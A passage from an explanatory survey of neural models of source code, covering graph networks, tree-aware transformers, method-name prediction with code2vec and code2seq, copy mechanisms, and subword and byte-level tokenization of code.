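*Learning to Represent Programs with Graphs* (Allamanis, Brockschmidt and Khademi, 2017) turns the syntax tree into a graph by adding edges that a tree can't have. Some connect each token to the next one in the text. Others connect a use of a variable to the places where the program may last have read or written it. In the line-counting method, an edge of this second kind runs from `count++` to `int count = 0`.

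Their *gated graph neural network* gives every node v a state vector h(v). At each step, every node sends a message along each of its edges, computed from its state with a grid of weights for that type of edge. Each node adds up its incoming messages and updates its state with a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM:

h′(v) = GRU(Σ m(u), h(v)), where the sum runs over the messages from v's neighbours u.

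The network updates all nodes at once, eight times. It has 20 edge types, counting both directions, and each node's state has 64 numbers, so the messages need 20 × 64 × 64 = 81,920 weights, regardless of the program's size.

The atoms are node types, subtokens, edge types and the data types of variables. The network averages the subtokens of a name, so it loses their order, as code2seq does. Summing messages also loses the order of a node's children, which is why the graph has edges between successive tokens.

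Allamanis and colleagues handle some unseen data types by combining each type's own vector with those of all its supertypes, taking the largest value in each position. In Java, `Scanner` is a kind of `Iterator`. If `Scanner` had never occurred in training, it would have no row of its own, but such a model could still give it a vector based on `Iterator`.

A message travels one edge per step, so after eight steps a node's state can depend only on nodes at most eight edges away. The two ends of the For path are within this limit, at five edges apart. Code2seq's limit of nine nodes also comes to eight edges. The network can process programs of any size, but it can't relate parts that are too far apart. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026) restates this limit for graph networks in general.

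More steps extend the reach but also cause a problem that Alon and Yahav named *over-squashing* in *On the Bottleneck of Graph Neural Networks and its Practical Implications* (2020). The number of nodes within reach can grow exponentially with the number of steps, while the state vector that holds their information stays the same size. Alon and Yahav built binary trees in which the root had to output the label of one particular leaf. At a depth of five, with 32 leaves, none of the four kinds of network they tried could fit even its training data perfectly.

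It's less clear how much this matters for real programs. *Position* (2026) questions the practical relevance of over-squashing and asks for evidence of measurable problems in applications. Alon and Yahav offer some evidence, having found that letting all nodes exchange messages in the last step improved results on several existing tasks, including finding misused variables in code. Allamanis and colleagues found that fewer than eight steps gave poor results and more than eight didn't help much. That could mean the relevant information was nearby, or that distant information arrived too compressed to use.

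### Giving a transformer the tree

A *transformer*, the kind of network behind today's large language models, avoids the step limit because any two tokens can interact directly. If xᵢ is the vector of token i, the attention score between tokens i and j is

αᵢⱼ = (xᵢ W_Q) · (xⱼ W_K) / √d

where W_Q and W_K are learned grids and d is the length of the vectors. Nothing in this formula depends on where the tokens are in the text or the tree, so designers have to add that information.

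Peng, Li and colleagues, in *Integrating Tree Path in Transformer for Code Representation*, add the path between the two tokens. As in code2seq, the atoms are node types, and a recurrent network (here a GRU running in both directions) turns the nodes of the path into a vector rᵢⱼ. The score becomes

αᵢⱼ = (xᵢ W_Q) · (xⱼ W_K + rᵢⱼ W_R) / √d

The model can therefore also build a vector for a new path made of known nodes. A function of 512 tokens has 130,816 pairs of tokens, but many pairs have the same path, and the model encodes each distinct path only once. Peng and colleagues limit each path to 32 nodes. They shorten longer paths by keeping 32 nodes at equal intervals, so two long paths that differ only in the omitted nodes become identical.

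*Language-Agnostic Representation Learning of Source Code from Structure and Context* (Zügner, Kirschstein and colleagues, 2021) uses distances in the tree instead, such as the number of edges between two nodes. The For path and the While path both have five edges, so this measure treats them as equal, and it would treat a path through a new construct the same way. The distance doesn't identify the constructs between the two names, although the model can still get the words `for` and `while` from the text. When Peng and colleagues replaced all the nodes in their paths with a single symbol, leaving only distances, F1 fell by one point on Python and three on Ruby.

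Other designs encode each token's position in the tree. One encoding, explained in *Trees in transformers* (2021), records the route from the root as a series of choices among children. If a node can have at most n children and the tree at most k levels, the code has n × k numbers. With n = 3 and k = 4, the first child of the root's third child would be 001 100 000 000, and a node's fourth child or a node five steps below the root would have no code. *Empirical Study of Transformers for Source Code* (2020) notes that the method assumes both limits are fairly small. Zügner and colleagues consider this assumption unrealistic for code, because a function call can have any number of arguments.

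In *Seamlessly Integrating Tree-Based Positional Embeddings into Transformer Models for Source Code Representation*, Bartkowiak and Graliński (2025) learn one table row for each depth and another for each position among siblings. This adds about 790,000 parameters to a model of 83.5 million, and the gains were small. Nodes in unrelated parts of the program get the same encoding if their depth and position match. A depth that never occurred in training is an unseen atom, and its row, if the table has one, still holds its random starting values.

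Niu and colleagues also build the vector of a path from its nodes, but each of their paths runs from the root to a leaf. The model accepts at most 100 paths of up to 30 nodes, but it seldom has to leave any out because there are fewer paths of this kind. The line-counting method, for example, has 12 instead of 66. One GRU processes the nodes of a path, and another processes the subtokens of the name at its end in order, so `intToString` and `stringToInt` can get different vectors.

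When a method contains two loops in a row, code2seq's paths record whether two names are in the same loop, but the shorter list of paths doesn't. In the shorter list, every path into either loop begins with Method, Block, For, so the node types alone don't distinguish the loops. The transformer also receives the order of the leaves and the text of the program, so it may be able to infer which loop a name is in, but it has to learn to do so from examples.

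## Predicting a whole label or building the output from parts

A model that can represent unfamiliar code may still need to output a method name that no method in the training data had. Code2vec picks a name from its table, whereas code2seq writes the name word by word, so it can output *neologisms*, names made of known parts that never occurred as a whole in training.

### One row for every name

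In the code that Alon and colleagues released, code2vec uses a softmax to choose a method's name from a table of up to 261,245 names. It can't output `findUserInfoByUserIdAndKey`, for example, if no training method had exactly that name. Alon and colleagues give this example and report that code2vec usually captures only the main idea in such cases, for instance `findUserInfo`.

Subtoken F1 penalizes this fairly lightly. All three predicted words are correct, and they cover three of the seven different words in the true name, so F1 is 0.6.

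The rows of the name table capture some relations between names. For example, the sum of the vectors for `equals` and `toLowerCase` is closest to the vector for `equalsIgnoreCase`. But this works only because `equalsIgnoreCase` has a row in the table; without one, the sum would be closest to some other stored name.

### One word at a time

Code2seq's output table holds up to 27,000 words instead of whole names. Its *decoder* is another LSTM, which starts from the average of the method's path vectors z₁, z₂, … and outputs one word per step. At step t, it computes

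- attention weights: αᵢ = softmax(hₜ W_a zᵢ), taken over all paths i
- a weighted average of the paths: cₜ = Σ αᵢ zᵢ
- word probabilities: p(yₜ) = softmax(W_s tanh(W_c [cₜ; hₜ]))

Here hₜ is the decoder's state, which depends on the words so far, and the W's are learned matrices. The decoder stops when it outputs an end symbol. A name's probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps, including the end symbol. If `count` has a probability of 0.5, `lines` after `count` has 0.6, and the end symbol after both has 0.9, then `countLines` has a probability of 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.27.

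Because the attention weights change at every step, different words of a name can draw on different paths. One of the test methods in the code2seq paper loops over a set and returns true if an entry equals a given string, ignoring case. The loop and the return value are good evidence for the word `contains`, and the call to `equalsIgnoreCase` for `ignore`. Code2seq can weight each at a different step, and it correctly predicted `containsIgnoreCase`. Code2vec also got this name right, since the name is common enough to have a row. For a method called `findNextPositivePowerOfTwo`, code2vec predicted `multiply` and code2seq predicted `getPowerOfTwo`.

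A vocabulary of 27,000 words allows 27,000³, or about 2 × 10¹³, three-word names, some 75 million times as many as code2vec's table holds. Nearly all of them are useless, like `linesLinesOf`. A decoder that gave them equal probabilities would produce the right one about once in 20 trillion attempts, so a useful decoder must give a high probability to the right word at each step. To produce `countBlankLines` without having seen that name in training, it must have learned from names like `countWords` and `skipBlankLines` that `blank` can follow `count` when the code skips or checks for empty strings.

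Code2seq can't produce a word outside its 27,000-word output vocabulary, and the released code allows at most six words per name by default. `findUserInfoByUserIdAndKey` has eight, so code2seq couldn't output it with these settings either. The closest it could come is `findUserInfoByUserId`.

### How much do new names matter?

In the code2vec paper, Alon and colleagues considered building names from words but decided against it. They had found that 13% of the names in their test set never appeared as a whole in training. They argued that such names are difficult or impossible to predict exactly by any method, and gave a convincing example: `imageFormatExceptionShouldProduceNotSuccessOperationResultWithMessage`.

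Alon and colleagues also used code2vec's training data to train two earlier models that build names from words. Fewer than 3% of each model's predictions were new names or contained a word from outside the vocabulary. In those cases, the correct name was more often a known one than a new one. They concluded that being able to form new names contributes very little.

The 3% figure describes two particular models, and neither was at its best in this experiment. Allamanis, Peng and Sutton (2016) introduced the first in *A Convolutional Attention Network for Extreme Summarization of Source Code*. They trained a separate model for each project and reported that a single model for all projects did significantly worse. The second was an LSTM designed to translate between code and English. Alon and colleagues cut its vectors and states from 400 numbers to 100 to fit it into the GPU's memory. The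 first model had an F1 of 33.9 on a sample of the test set, and the second had 26.6 on the whole set, compared with 58.4 for code2vec.

Weak models probably produce few neologisms because short, common names are the safest guess when the evidence is unclear. The code2seq paper shows four predictions by the model of Allamanis and colleagues, which was trained on a different dataset. The predictions are `add`, `get`, `test` and `is`, and one-word names like these are almost never new.

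The two percentages are also weak evidence that new names are unimportant. If 13% of methods had new names and under 3% of predictions were new, the models produced new names for less than a quarter of the methods that needed one, even if every new prediction was for such a method. The gap could just as well mean that these decoders were bad at detecting when a new name was needed.

*A Context-based Automated Approach for Method Name Consistency Checking and Suggestion* (Li, Wang and Nguyen, 2021) presents DeepName, a later model with a better decoder that also builds names from words. New names made up 11.9% of its suggestions, about four times the rate of the earlier models. These names had a precision of 57.6% and a recall of 55.1%, so most of the words in them were right.

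DeepName generated the exact name for 44.3% of methods, including 2.1% for which that name had not occurred in training. When DeepName generated a new name, the name was exactly right about 18% of the time (2.1 / 11.9), compared with about 48% when it generated a name that had occurred in training (42.2 / 88.1).

So Alon and colleagues were roughly right about exact matches, where new names add only about two percentage points even for a stronger model. But they were too quick to infer from the 3% that a decoder has little to offer. Many of the new names DeepName produces are partly right, and words recur far more often than whole names, so a decoder should also help with names that are rare but not new. When Alon and colleagues later made code2seq choose among whole names, its F1 fell by 17 points. DeepName's results don't isolate the decoder's contribution, though, because the model also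 uses code from outside the method.

### Is word-by-word output slow?

Alon and colleagues' second reason for predicting whole names was speed. Code2vec named about 1,000 methods per second, compared with five per second for the LSTM and one every ten seconds for the model of Allamanis and colleagues. They attributed the difference to the complexity of the slower models and to *beam search*, which keeps several unfinished names as candidates at once.

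Beam search is useful because the most probable first word doesn't always begin the most probable name. Suppose `get` has a probability of 0.5 as the first word and `count` has 0.4. The most probable word after `get` is `number`, at 0.3, while `lines` follows `count` with a probability of 0.8. A decoder that always takes the most probable next word produces `getNumber`, which has a probability of 0.15, ignoring the end symbol. A beam search that keeps the two most probable beginnings also finds `countLines`, which has a probability of 0.32. Keeping ten beginnings instead of one takes about ten times as much computation in the decoder.

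However, a decoder can work without beam search, and code2seq's released code turns it off by default. The output layer then needs fairly little computation. For a three-word name, code2seq runs this layer four times, including once for the end symbol. Each run multiplies a list of 320 numbers by 27,000 rows of the same length, so the four runs together take about 35 million multiplications. Code2vec runs its output layer only once, but that layer has 261,245 rows of 384 numbers, so it takes about 100 million.

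Five names per second is plenty for a programmer who wants a suggestion for one method, but speed matters a great deal to someone who wants to name millions.

### Copying words from the input

New software brings new words as well as new combinations of words, and a decoder with a fixed word list can't output them. A *copy mechanism* offers a partial solution, since the missing word often occurs somewhere in the method's body. At each step, the model of Allamanis and colleagues computes a number λ between 0 and 1, the probability of copying. The probability of the next word w is

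P(w) = λ Σ κᵢ + (1 − λ) n(w)

where κᵢ is the probability of copying the word at position i, the sum runs over all positions where w occurs, and n(w) is the probability of w according to the ordinary word table. If w isn't in the table, the second term is zero, but the first can still be large. During training, the model gets almost no credit for outputting "unknown" when it could have copied the right word.

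Allamanis and colleagues give the example of a method whose only line is `this.useBrowserCache = useBrowserCache;`. The model takes the first word, `set`, from its table, with λ at 0.012. It mostly copies the next three words, `use`, `browser` and `cache`, with λ at 0.974, 0.969 and 0.583. The result, `setUseBrowserCache`, is correct.

Across ten Java projects, an average of 4.4% of the words in the test names were outside the vocabulary. The copy mechanism got 10.5% of these right with its first suggestion and 19.4% with the best of five. Models without copying get none of them right. Copying raised the overall F1 only from 43.6 to 44.7, as expected when so few words are out of vocabulary.

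A model with a copy mechanism can output only words from its vocabulary or its input. One test method, whose real name is `getAspectRatio`, returns `width / height`. The model's top suggestion was `get` followed by the unknown symbol. It correctly predicted that an unfamiliar word came next, but couldn't produce `aspect` because the word was in neither its vocabulary nor the input.

*An empirical study on Java method name suggestion* (Wang, Kang and Li, 2022) found that in 43% of about 2.1 million Java methods, no word of the method's name occurs in its body. A model can't get any of these names by copying from the body, though many consist of ordinary words that its vocabulary would contain. Code2seq had an F1 of 0.38 on these methods and 0.67 on the others. Since code2seq has no copy mechanism, the gap suggests that having words from the name in the body also helps a model choose them from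 its vocabulary.

Designers can give the model more text to copy from. Li and colleagues describe a method whose only statement calls `calculateFlowLayout(false)`. An earlier model that used the method's own text suggested `getFlow`. DeepName also uses the code of the methods being called, where it found all the words of the correct name, `getPreferredSize`. *Deep Learning-Based Identification of Inconsistent Method Names* (2025) describes a more recent model that uses the names of other methods in the same file and in imported files.

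A larger context is more likely to contain the right word. But it doesn't help when a programmer is the first to use `aspect` in a project and the word is also missing from the model's vocabulary. To predict the word in that case, the model has to build it from smaller units, such as subwords.

DeepName also has a component, the *non-copy mechanism*, that makes some new names less likely. It lowers the score of a word that never followed the current word in training. For a method called `declareGrouping`, it lowers the scores of `declareSchool` and `declareStudent`, since neither `school` nor `student` ever came after `declare`. Li and colleagues added it to improve accuracy, and it probably does on average. But in a program for managing schools, `declareStudent` might be the right name, and the mechanism would still lower its score.

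### Generating code as a tree

A method name is a short list of words, but a model that completes programs has to output code, which has a nested structure. Alon, Sadaka and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Language Models of Code*, remove an expression from a program and have a model generate the missing part of the syntax tree, one node at a time. The probability of a tree is the product of the probabilities of its nodes, each given all the nodes before it:

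P(tree) = Π P(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

For `x > 1`, the model generates a Greater node, then a Name node under it, then the word `x`, and then the number `1`. It needs one kind of stop symbol to end a name after its last word and another to mark that a node has no more children.

Before each step, the model gathers the paths from all existing leaves to the place where the next node will go. An LSTM turns each path into a vector, much as in code2seq, and a transformer lets these vectors influence each other. The model then averages the resulting vectors, with weights that depend on the path from the root to the current position. Once it has generated `x`, the path from `x` also helps it choose what to compare `x` with.

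Some earlier tree generators chose a whole grammar rule at each step. To produce `str.Substring(3)`, such a model has to pick a rule for calling `Substring` with one argument before it generates `str` or `3`. The node-by-node model can start with a node for the call, then generate the object, the method's name, and as many arguments as the call needs. Because it builds the call from smaller parts, it can also produce arrangements for which the training data supplied no rule.

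For names, the model has a table of only 1,000 words and a *syntactic copy mechanism*. If h is the vector for the current position, it scores a leaf ℓ of the existing tree and a word w of the table as follows:

- copying: s(ℓ) = H(ℓ) · W_c · h
- generating: s(w) = E(w) · h

H(ℓ) is the vector of the path from the leaf, so the score depends on how the leaf relates to the gap in the tree. The model adds the scores for the same word and applies softmax. It can copy a whole name or part of one. If `getX` occurs in the program and `X` is an unknown word, the model can take `set` from its table, copy `X`, and produce `setX`.

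Alon and colleagues tested the model on 20,000 expressions from a Java project that was not in the training data. They left out expressions that also appeared elsewhere in the same method, so the model couldn't copy the whole answer. The C# test had 3,305 expressions with simple data types and no calls to user-defined functions. The next table shows how often the first suggestion was exactly right.

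| Model | Java | C# |
|---|---|---|
| Tree model | 18.04% | 37.61% |
| LSTM that reads and writes text, with copying | 16.93% | 26.42% |
| Code2seq | 10.68% | 6.20% |
| Tree model without copying, with 25,000 words | 10.72% | not tested |

The lead over the LSTM is large in C# but only about one percentage point in Java, or about 220 expressions, all from one project. In Java, copying made more difference than the tree did, and a vocabulary 25 times as large didn't make up for removing copying.

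Alon and colleagues also tested models that mixed trees and text. A model that encoded the surrounding code as text and generated a tree got 12.12% of the Java answers exactly right, and one that encoded the code as tree paths and generated text got 12.95%. Both did worse than the LSTM, which used text for input and output. Generating a tree evidently helped only when the model also processed the surrounding code as a tree, and Alon and colleagues conclude that the input and output should use the same kind of representation when both are code.

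### What a grammar guarantees

If a generator chooses only among the continuations that a language's grammar allows, and finishes the tree, its output will parse, with no missing brackets or loops without bodies. Generators that choose whole grammar rules guarantee this automatically. The tree model's softmax covers all node types, so the model has to learn which ones fit where unless its designers add a filter to exclude invalid choices.

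Code that parses can still be wrong, however. The tree model's first suggestion had the correct structure in 39.10% of the Java tests, but was entirely correct in only 18.04%. In the other 21% of the tests, the structure was correct but at least one name or value was wrong. In 74% of these cases, only one was wrong. For example, the model suggested `value.length() > 0` where the programmer had written `value.length() > 55`. The incorrect suggestion still parses, compiles and looks sensible.

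A compiler can catch some errors that a grammar can't. In one example, the expression missing from a method called `getProgress` was `this.currentAttempt.getProgress()`. The model ranked `this.currentAttempt.getCount()` first, with a probability of 31.3%, although the object has no `getCount` method. The correct answer came fifth, with 0.9%. Three of the four suggestions above it wouldn't compile, so a compiler check would have moved it up to second, behind `-1`, which does compile.

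## Subwords, bytes and the names that programmers invent

Splitting names into words doesn't help with a word that is missing from the model's vocabulary, such as `gridify` in `gridifyLayout`. How much splitting helps therefore depends on how often programmers use new words rather than new combinations of known ones.

### Eleven million names

In *Big Code != Big Vocabulary*, Karampatsis, Babii and colleagues (2020) used a corpus of 13,362 Java projects. They built a vocabulary from the training projects and measured how many of the distinct words in separate test projects were missing from it.

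| Unit | Distinct units in training | Missing, full table | Missing, 75,000 commonest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole names | 11.6 million | 42% | 79% |
| Names split at capitals and underscores | 1.27 million | 8% | 20% |
| Subwords (explained below) | about 10,000 | 0% | 0% |

The first row includes words from comments and the other two don't, but removing comments only lowers the 42% to 38%.

Splitting names into words removes most unknown names, but a table of 75,000 words still lacks one in five of the distinct words in the new projects, and a full table needs over a million rows. The model would learn most of those rows poorly, because 81% of the words occur ten times or fewer in the training code, compared with 83% of whole names.

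These percentages count each distinct word once, so a name used only once weighs as much as `i`. New words make up a much smaller share of all word occurrences in code.

### Byte-pair encoding by hand

*Byte-pair encoding* (BPE), originally a method for compressing data, splits names by frequency instead of naming conventions. It starts from single characters, finds the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in a sample, and merges that pair into a new unit. It then recounts the pairs and repeats the process until it reaches a number of merges that the designers chose in advance. The resulting units are called *subwords*.

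Suppose the sample contains `count` five times, `point` four times and `print` three times. The pair n+t occurs in all three names, 12 times in total, so it merges first. In this example, ties go to the pair that comes first.

| Merge | Pair | Occurrences | `count` | `point` | `print` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | c o u n t | p o i n t | p r i n t |
| 1 | n + t | 12 | c o u nt | p o i nt | p r i nt |
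| 2 | i + nt | 7 | c o u nt | p o int | p r int |
| 3 | c + o | 5 | co u nt | p o int | p r int |
| 4 | co + u | 5 | cou nt | p o int | p r int |
| 5 | cou + nt | 5 | count | p o int | p r int |
| 6 | p + o | 4 | count | po int | p r int |
| 7 | po + int | 4 | count | point | p r int |

To encode a new name, the *tokenizer* (the program that cuts up text) splits it into characters and applies the same merges in the same order. The name `recount` becomes `r`, `e`, `count`, and `point_count` becomes `point`, `_`, `count`. But `pointCounter` becomes `point`, `C`, `o`, `u`, `nt`, `e`, `r`, because a capital `C` is a different character and the merges that built `count` don't apply to it.

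Real vocabularies are built with thousands of merges, and their units often look sensible. With 5,000 merges, Karampatsis and colleagues split `DefaultMutableTreeNode` into `Default`, `Mutable` and `TreeNode`. BPE also split `httpclientlib` into `http`, `client` and `lib`, although the name has no capitals to mark the boundaries.

The order of merges can also produce strange units. In *Can Identifier Splitting Improve Open-Vocabulary Language Model of Code?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2022) give the example of `getCategory`, which their tokenizer split into `getC`, `ateg` and `ory`. Its vocabulary contained `Category`, but as entry 9,096, while `getC` was entry 1,383, so the tokenizer had already merged the C into `getC` before it reached the merge for `Category`.

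### What BPE guarantees

If a tokenizer keeps every individual character in its vocabulary, it can spell out any name made of those characters. Other characters would still be unknown, and Karampatsis and colleagues would have needed about 5,000 extra entries to cover all the non-ASCII characters in their data. Many tokenizers therefore start from bytes. Computers store all text as bytes, and a byte has only 256 possible values, so 256 base units are enough to encode any string in any script. This works only if the vocabulary includes all 256, and at least one tokenizer compared in *TokEval* (2026) can't represent them all.

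The guarantee also covers output. Softmax gives every subword a nonzero probability, so the model can output any name, though possibly with a probability of one in a trillion.

Splitting names into subwords makes the token sequence longer. With 10,000 BPE merges, the Java corpus became 37% longer. Splitting at capitals and underscores instead made it 57% longer, probably because BPE keeps common compound names in one piece. A transformer compares every pair of tokens, so 37% more tokens means about 1.9 times as many pairs.

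Subwords also fit badly with syntax trees, as *A Simple Approach for Handling Out-of-Vocabulary Identifiers in Deep Learning* points out. A name is one leaf of the tree but may be several subwords, so a model that uses tree paths needs a way to match the two. A subword can also straddle two leaves, for example when it joins a dot to the beginning of a method name. *LangMAP* (2026) presents a way to adapt tokenization to each language, which brought subword boundaries closer to leaf boundaries for all 72 combinations of eight tokenizers and nine programming languages. The changes were small; for example, the share of identifiers split into several subwords fell by 0.9 percentage points.

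### Does an open vocabulary improve predictions?

Karampatsis and colleagues trained three small recurrent networks on 107 Java projects. The networks had the same architecture except for their vocabularies. For each token in the test projects, each network gave a ranked list of ten suggestions based on the code before it. A correct suggestion scores 1 in first place, 1/2 in second and 1/10 in tenth, and a list without the correct token scores 0. The table gives the average of these scores, the *mean reciprocal rank* (MRR), multiplied by 100.

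"Adapted" means that after predicting each stretch of a test project, the network could also learn from it through a single small adjustment of its weights.

| Vocabulary | All tokens, not adapted | All tokens, adapted | Identifiers only, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole names, closed | 62.3 | 71.0 | 37.2 |
| Split at capitals and underscores | 54.0 | 64.1 | 45.3 |
| BPE | 63.8 | 77.0 | 52.7 |

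Without adaptation, BPE beat the closed vocabulary by only 1.5 points, and on Python the two tied at 81.7. The small gap makes sense because much of a program consists of punctuation, keywords and common names, which a closed vocabulary handles well. And when a programmer first uses an invented name, a model has little chance of guessing it, even if it can build the name from subwords.

With adaptation, the BPE model's advantage over the closed model grew to six points, and to more than 15 on identifiers. Karampatsis and colleagues suggest that the BPE model can learn how a project uses its own new names, while the closed model has no units for learning this. So the open vocabulary seems to matter mostly because it lets a model learn new names. Training on the full corpus instead of 107 projects also raised the unadapted BPE model's score from 63.8 to 70.8, a much larger gain than the 1.5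 points from opening the vocabulary.

The model that split names at capitals and underscores did worst overall but clearly better than the closed one on identifiers.

Shi and colleagues tried combining BPE with word splitting on C code. Splitting every name into words before applying BPE lowered the MRR on identifiers from 21.8 to 20.6. A hybrid scored 23.2. It learned its merges from both the original and the split names, and split a name into words only if BPE would otherwise have broken it up. Common names such as `toString` therefore stay whole, and `getCategory` becomes `get` and `Category`. The improvement is modest, and most identifiers were still missing from the top ten suggestions.

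### Placeholders for rare names

A system can replace rare names with numbered placeholders instead of cutting them into pieces. `my_x - my_y` then becomes `VAR1 - VAR2` instead of unknown minus unknown. Within one piece of code, a name always gets the same placeholder, so the model can tell which variables are the same.

Finding a bug often depends on telling one name from another. *A Simple Approach for Handling Out-of-Vocabulary Identifiers in Deep Learning* gives the example of a program that opens a file with `with open(myfnm) as myfp` and then calls `myfnm.read()` instead of `myfp.read()`. If both names become "unknown", the wrong call looks the same as the right one, and the model can't detect the bug.

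Its experiments used a transformer that had to find such a misused variable and point to the right one. With a table of the 10,000 most common Python names, the transformer repaired 79.4% of the bugs when rare names became "unknown" and 87.7% when they became placeholders. Even with practically all names replaced by placeholders, it repaired 81.9%, slightly more than the best result with the unknown symbol at any table size (81.4%). Enlarging the table to all 622,000 names gave 80.2%, slightly less than a table of the 50,000 most common. A rare name's row in the table gets little training, whereas a placeholder like `VAR1` occurs thousands of times.

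On code completion with the same 10,000 Python names, placeholders achieved a mean reciprocal rank (MRR) of 65.3, a model that could copy names from earlier code achieved 64.9, and the unknown symbol achieved 51.8.

But a placeholder discards all the information in a name. `maxRetries` and `userEmail` might both become `VAR1` in different functions. The model also can't write a new name, and the completion test gave no credit for the first occurrence of any name that had become a placeholder. Placeholders suit tasks that depend on recognizing when two names are the same, such as repairing a misused variable, but they don't help with naming a method. The experiments didn't include BPE, so they don't show which approach is better where both would work.

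### Subwords that the model hardly ever saw

Most current language models use some version of BPE, so a name can no longer be out of vocabulary, but it can still contain units the model has learned almost nothing about. Chizhov, Bogomolov and Yamshchikov (2026), in *From Where Words Come*, examined these *under-trained tokens* in models of code.

Entry 48,263 in the vocabulary of StarCoder2, an openly available model, appears to be a variable name that contains the placeholder text "Lorem ipsum dolor", with "ipsum" misspelt as "ipum". Presumably the name occurred very often in one project in the tokenizer's sample, and BPE merged it step by step into a single unit. No other project is likely to use that unit or the fragments that BPE built on the way to it.

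Other under-trained tokens are by-products of building tokens for ordinary words. To build `BOOLEAN`, BPE may first create `OOLEAN`. Once `BOOLEAN` has its own token, `OOLEAN` hardly ever appears by itself, but it keeps its row in the embedding table.

Chizhov and colleagues ranked the tokens in each vocabulary by how closely their vectors resembled those of tokens known to be unused, and examined the top 2%. In StarCoder2, 44% of these tokens were names of variables or functions, or parts of such names. In Qwen2.5-Coder and CodeGemma, which have much larger vocabularies, the figure was about 1% or less, and most of the top 2% came from non-Latin scripts.

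They also changed the rule for choosing merges. Standard BPE picks the pair with the highest frequency F. Their best version picks the pair with the highest value of

F × log R × L

where R is the number of repositories that contain the pair and L is the number of programming languages. A pair that occurs 10,000 times in a single repository scores zero, because log 1 = 0. A pair that occurs 500 times across 100 repositories and five languages scores about 500 × 4.6 × 5 = 11,500.

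To test this, they trained language models with 100 million parameters and asked each one to repeat its 646 most suspicious tokens. A token counted as under-trained if the model gave it a probability below 1%. With standard BPE, 640 of the 646 tokens were under-trained, compared with 44 under the new rule. The new vocabulary also compressed code from later projects slightly better. The models were too small for a serious test of programming, so it isn't clear how much the change would improve generated code.

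The 640 failures are an extreme case of a model mishandling something it can express. The model has a row for the token and only has to repeat it, but it can't. Code2vec has much the same problem with a path that occurred in only one training method.

### The same program, cut differently

A compiler reads `n.factorial` and `n. factorial` as the same three tokens. A subword tokenizer may split the first into `n`, `.factor` and `ial`, and the second into `n`, `.` and `factorial`, with the space attached to the last piece. In *TOKDRIFT*, Li, Deng and Nie (2025) studied how much such differences affect language models. They changed Java and Python programs in 24 ways that don't alter what the programs do. Six of these change the style of names, for example from `sortedLst` to `sorted_lst`, and 18 insert spaces.

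Nine models then had to fix bugs in the programs, translate them between the two languages, or describe them in words. The model had to write each described program again from the description, so that tests could check all three tasks.

Li and colleagues define *sensitivity* as the share of altered programs whose outcome changes from correct to incorrect or the reverse. Suppose a benchmark has 200 programs and a rule alters 150 of them. If six outcomes go from correct to incorrect and four go the other way, sensitivity is 10/150, or 6.7%, although accuracy across all 200 programs falls by only one percentage point.

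Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the strongest of the nine models, had an average sensitivity of 6.09%, but its sensitivity to a single rule reached 60%. The 60% may be partly chance, because only altered programs count and some rules alter few programs. Across all nine models, sensitivity averaged 9.3% for naming changes and 8.3% for spacing changes. Accuracy changed less, because flips from right to wrong and from wrong to right partly cancel out. The largest drop in accuracy was from 43.2% to 34.9%, for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on Java, when Li and colleagues added spaces after all operators.

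These flips may also have causes other than tokenization. Changing `sortedLst` to `sorted_lst` in a Java program breaks Java's naming convention, which may affect a model's output however the tokenizer splits the name. Inserted spaces can also be unusual. In Java code on GitHub, `( )` is only 0.14% as common as `()`, so even a model that read one character at a time would have relatively few examples of it in training.

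Li and colleagues found some evidence that where names are split into fragments matters in itself. They compared programs in which at least one name broke into different fragments with programs in which all names kept theirs. Under the naming rules, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B had a sensitivity of 10.6% in the first group and 6.6% in the second. Program length might explain some of this difference, because longer programs contain more names, which makes them more likely to be in the first group, and they may also be harder to get right. The 6.6% shows that some outcomes still flip when the names keep their fragments.

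The models partly recover from differences in tokenization. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the vectors for the original and altered code are almost unrelated at the input, as expected when each token has its own row in the embedding table, but become similar in the middle layers. For two of the spacing rules, including the one that produces `( )`, they remain fairly different. Larger models were usually less sensitive to spacing, but size made no significant difference for naming. All nine models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may well be more robust.

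### Prompts that end inside a token

A related problem arises when a programmer stops typing in the middle of a token. In many vocabularies, the three characters `():` form a single token, which the tokenizer uses whenever the training data contains `def main():`. If a prompt ends with `def main()`, the tokenizer has to encode the brackets without the colon. Brackets encoded this way were never followed by a colon in the training data, so the model gives the colon a very low probability even though it is the obvious next character.

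Both pieces are familiar, but their arrangement is an unseen combination. It is one that the tokenizer itself kept out of the training data.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are you going to finish that?*, measured how often this could happen. In Python code, 68% of punctuation characters end in the middle of a token under the Qwen 3 and Llama 3 tokenizers, compared with 25% under Gemma's. They then gave models a complete program and asked them to repeat it, with the start of the repetition already supplied. When the supplied text ended inside a token, Qwen3-32B continued correctly 5% of the time. When it was cut back to the nearest token boundary, the model continued correctly 88% of the time. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 5% and 99%. Larger models in the same family did no better, perhaps because they have learned the tokenizer's patterns more thoroughly.

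Xu and colleagues deliberately picked prompts that would cause trouble, so the failure rate in ordinary use is lower than 95%. Chat systems mostly avoid the problem because they put a marker between the user's text and the reply, so it mainly affects tools that continue code at the cursor.

It can also be fixed without retraining. *Token healing* removes the last token of the prompt and restricts the model's next token to those that begin with the removed text. This raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on code to 94%. ByteSampler considers every tokenization compatible with the prompt, and needed only about one extra run of the model per prompt. It reached 100%, so the model was evidently already able to continue the code correctly.

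### Doing without subwords

A *byte-level* model uses only the 256 byte values as its basic units. A name is therefore encoded as the same bytes wherever it occurs, and a prompt can't end inside a token unless it ends inside a character. But a typical subword covers about four bytes, so byte sequences are roughly four times as long as subword sequences. Many byte-level models reduce the computation by grouping bytes into patches, then processing the patches with a large network and the individual bytes with a small one.

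Maliyawala and Lisal (2026), in *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data*, trained a byte-level model of this kind and a BPE model with a vocabulary of 8,000, each with about 350 million parameters. Both processed the same 10 billion bytes of text, a tenth of it code, in the same order. Their main measure was *bits per byte*, the average −log₂ of the probability a model assigns to each byte of unseen text, where lower is better. On code, the BPE model scored 0.600 bits per byte and the byte-level model 0.656, or 9.3% more.

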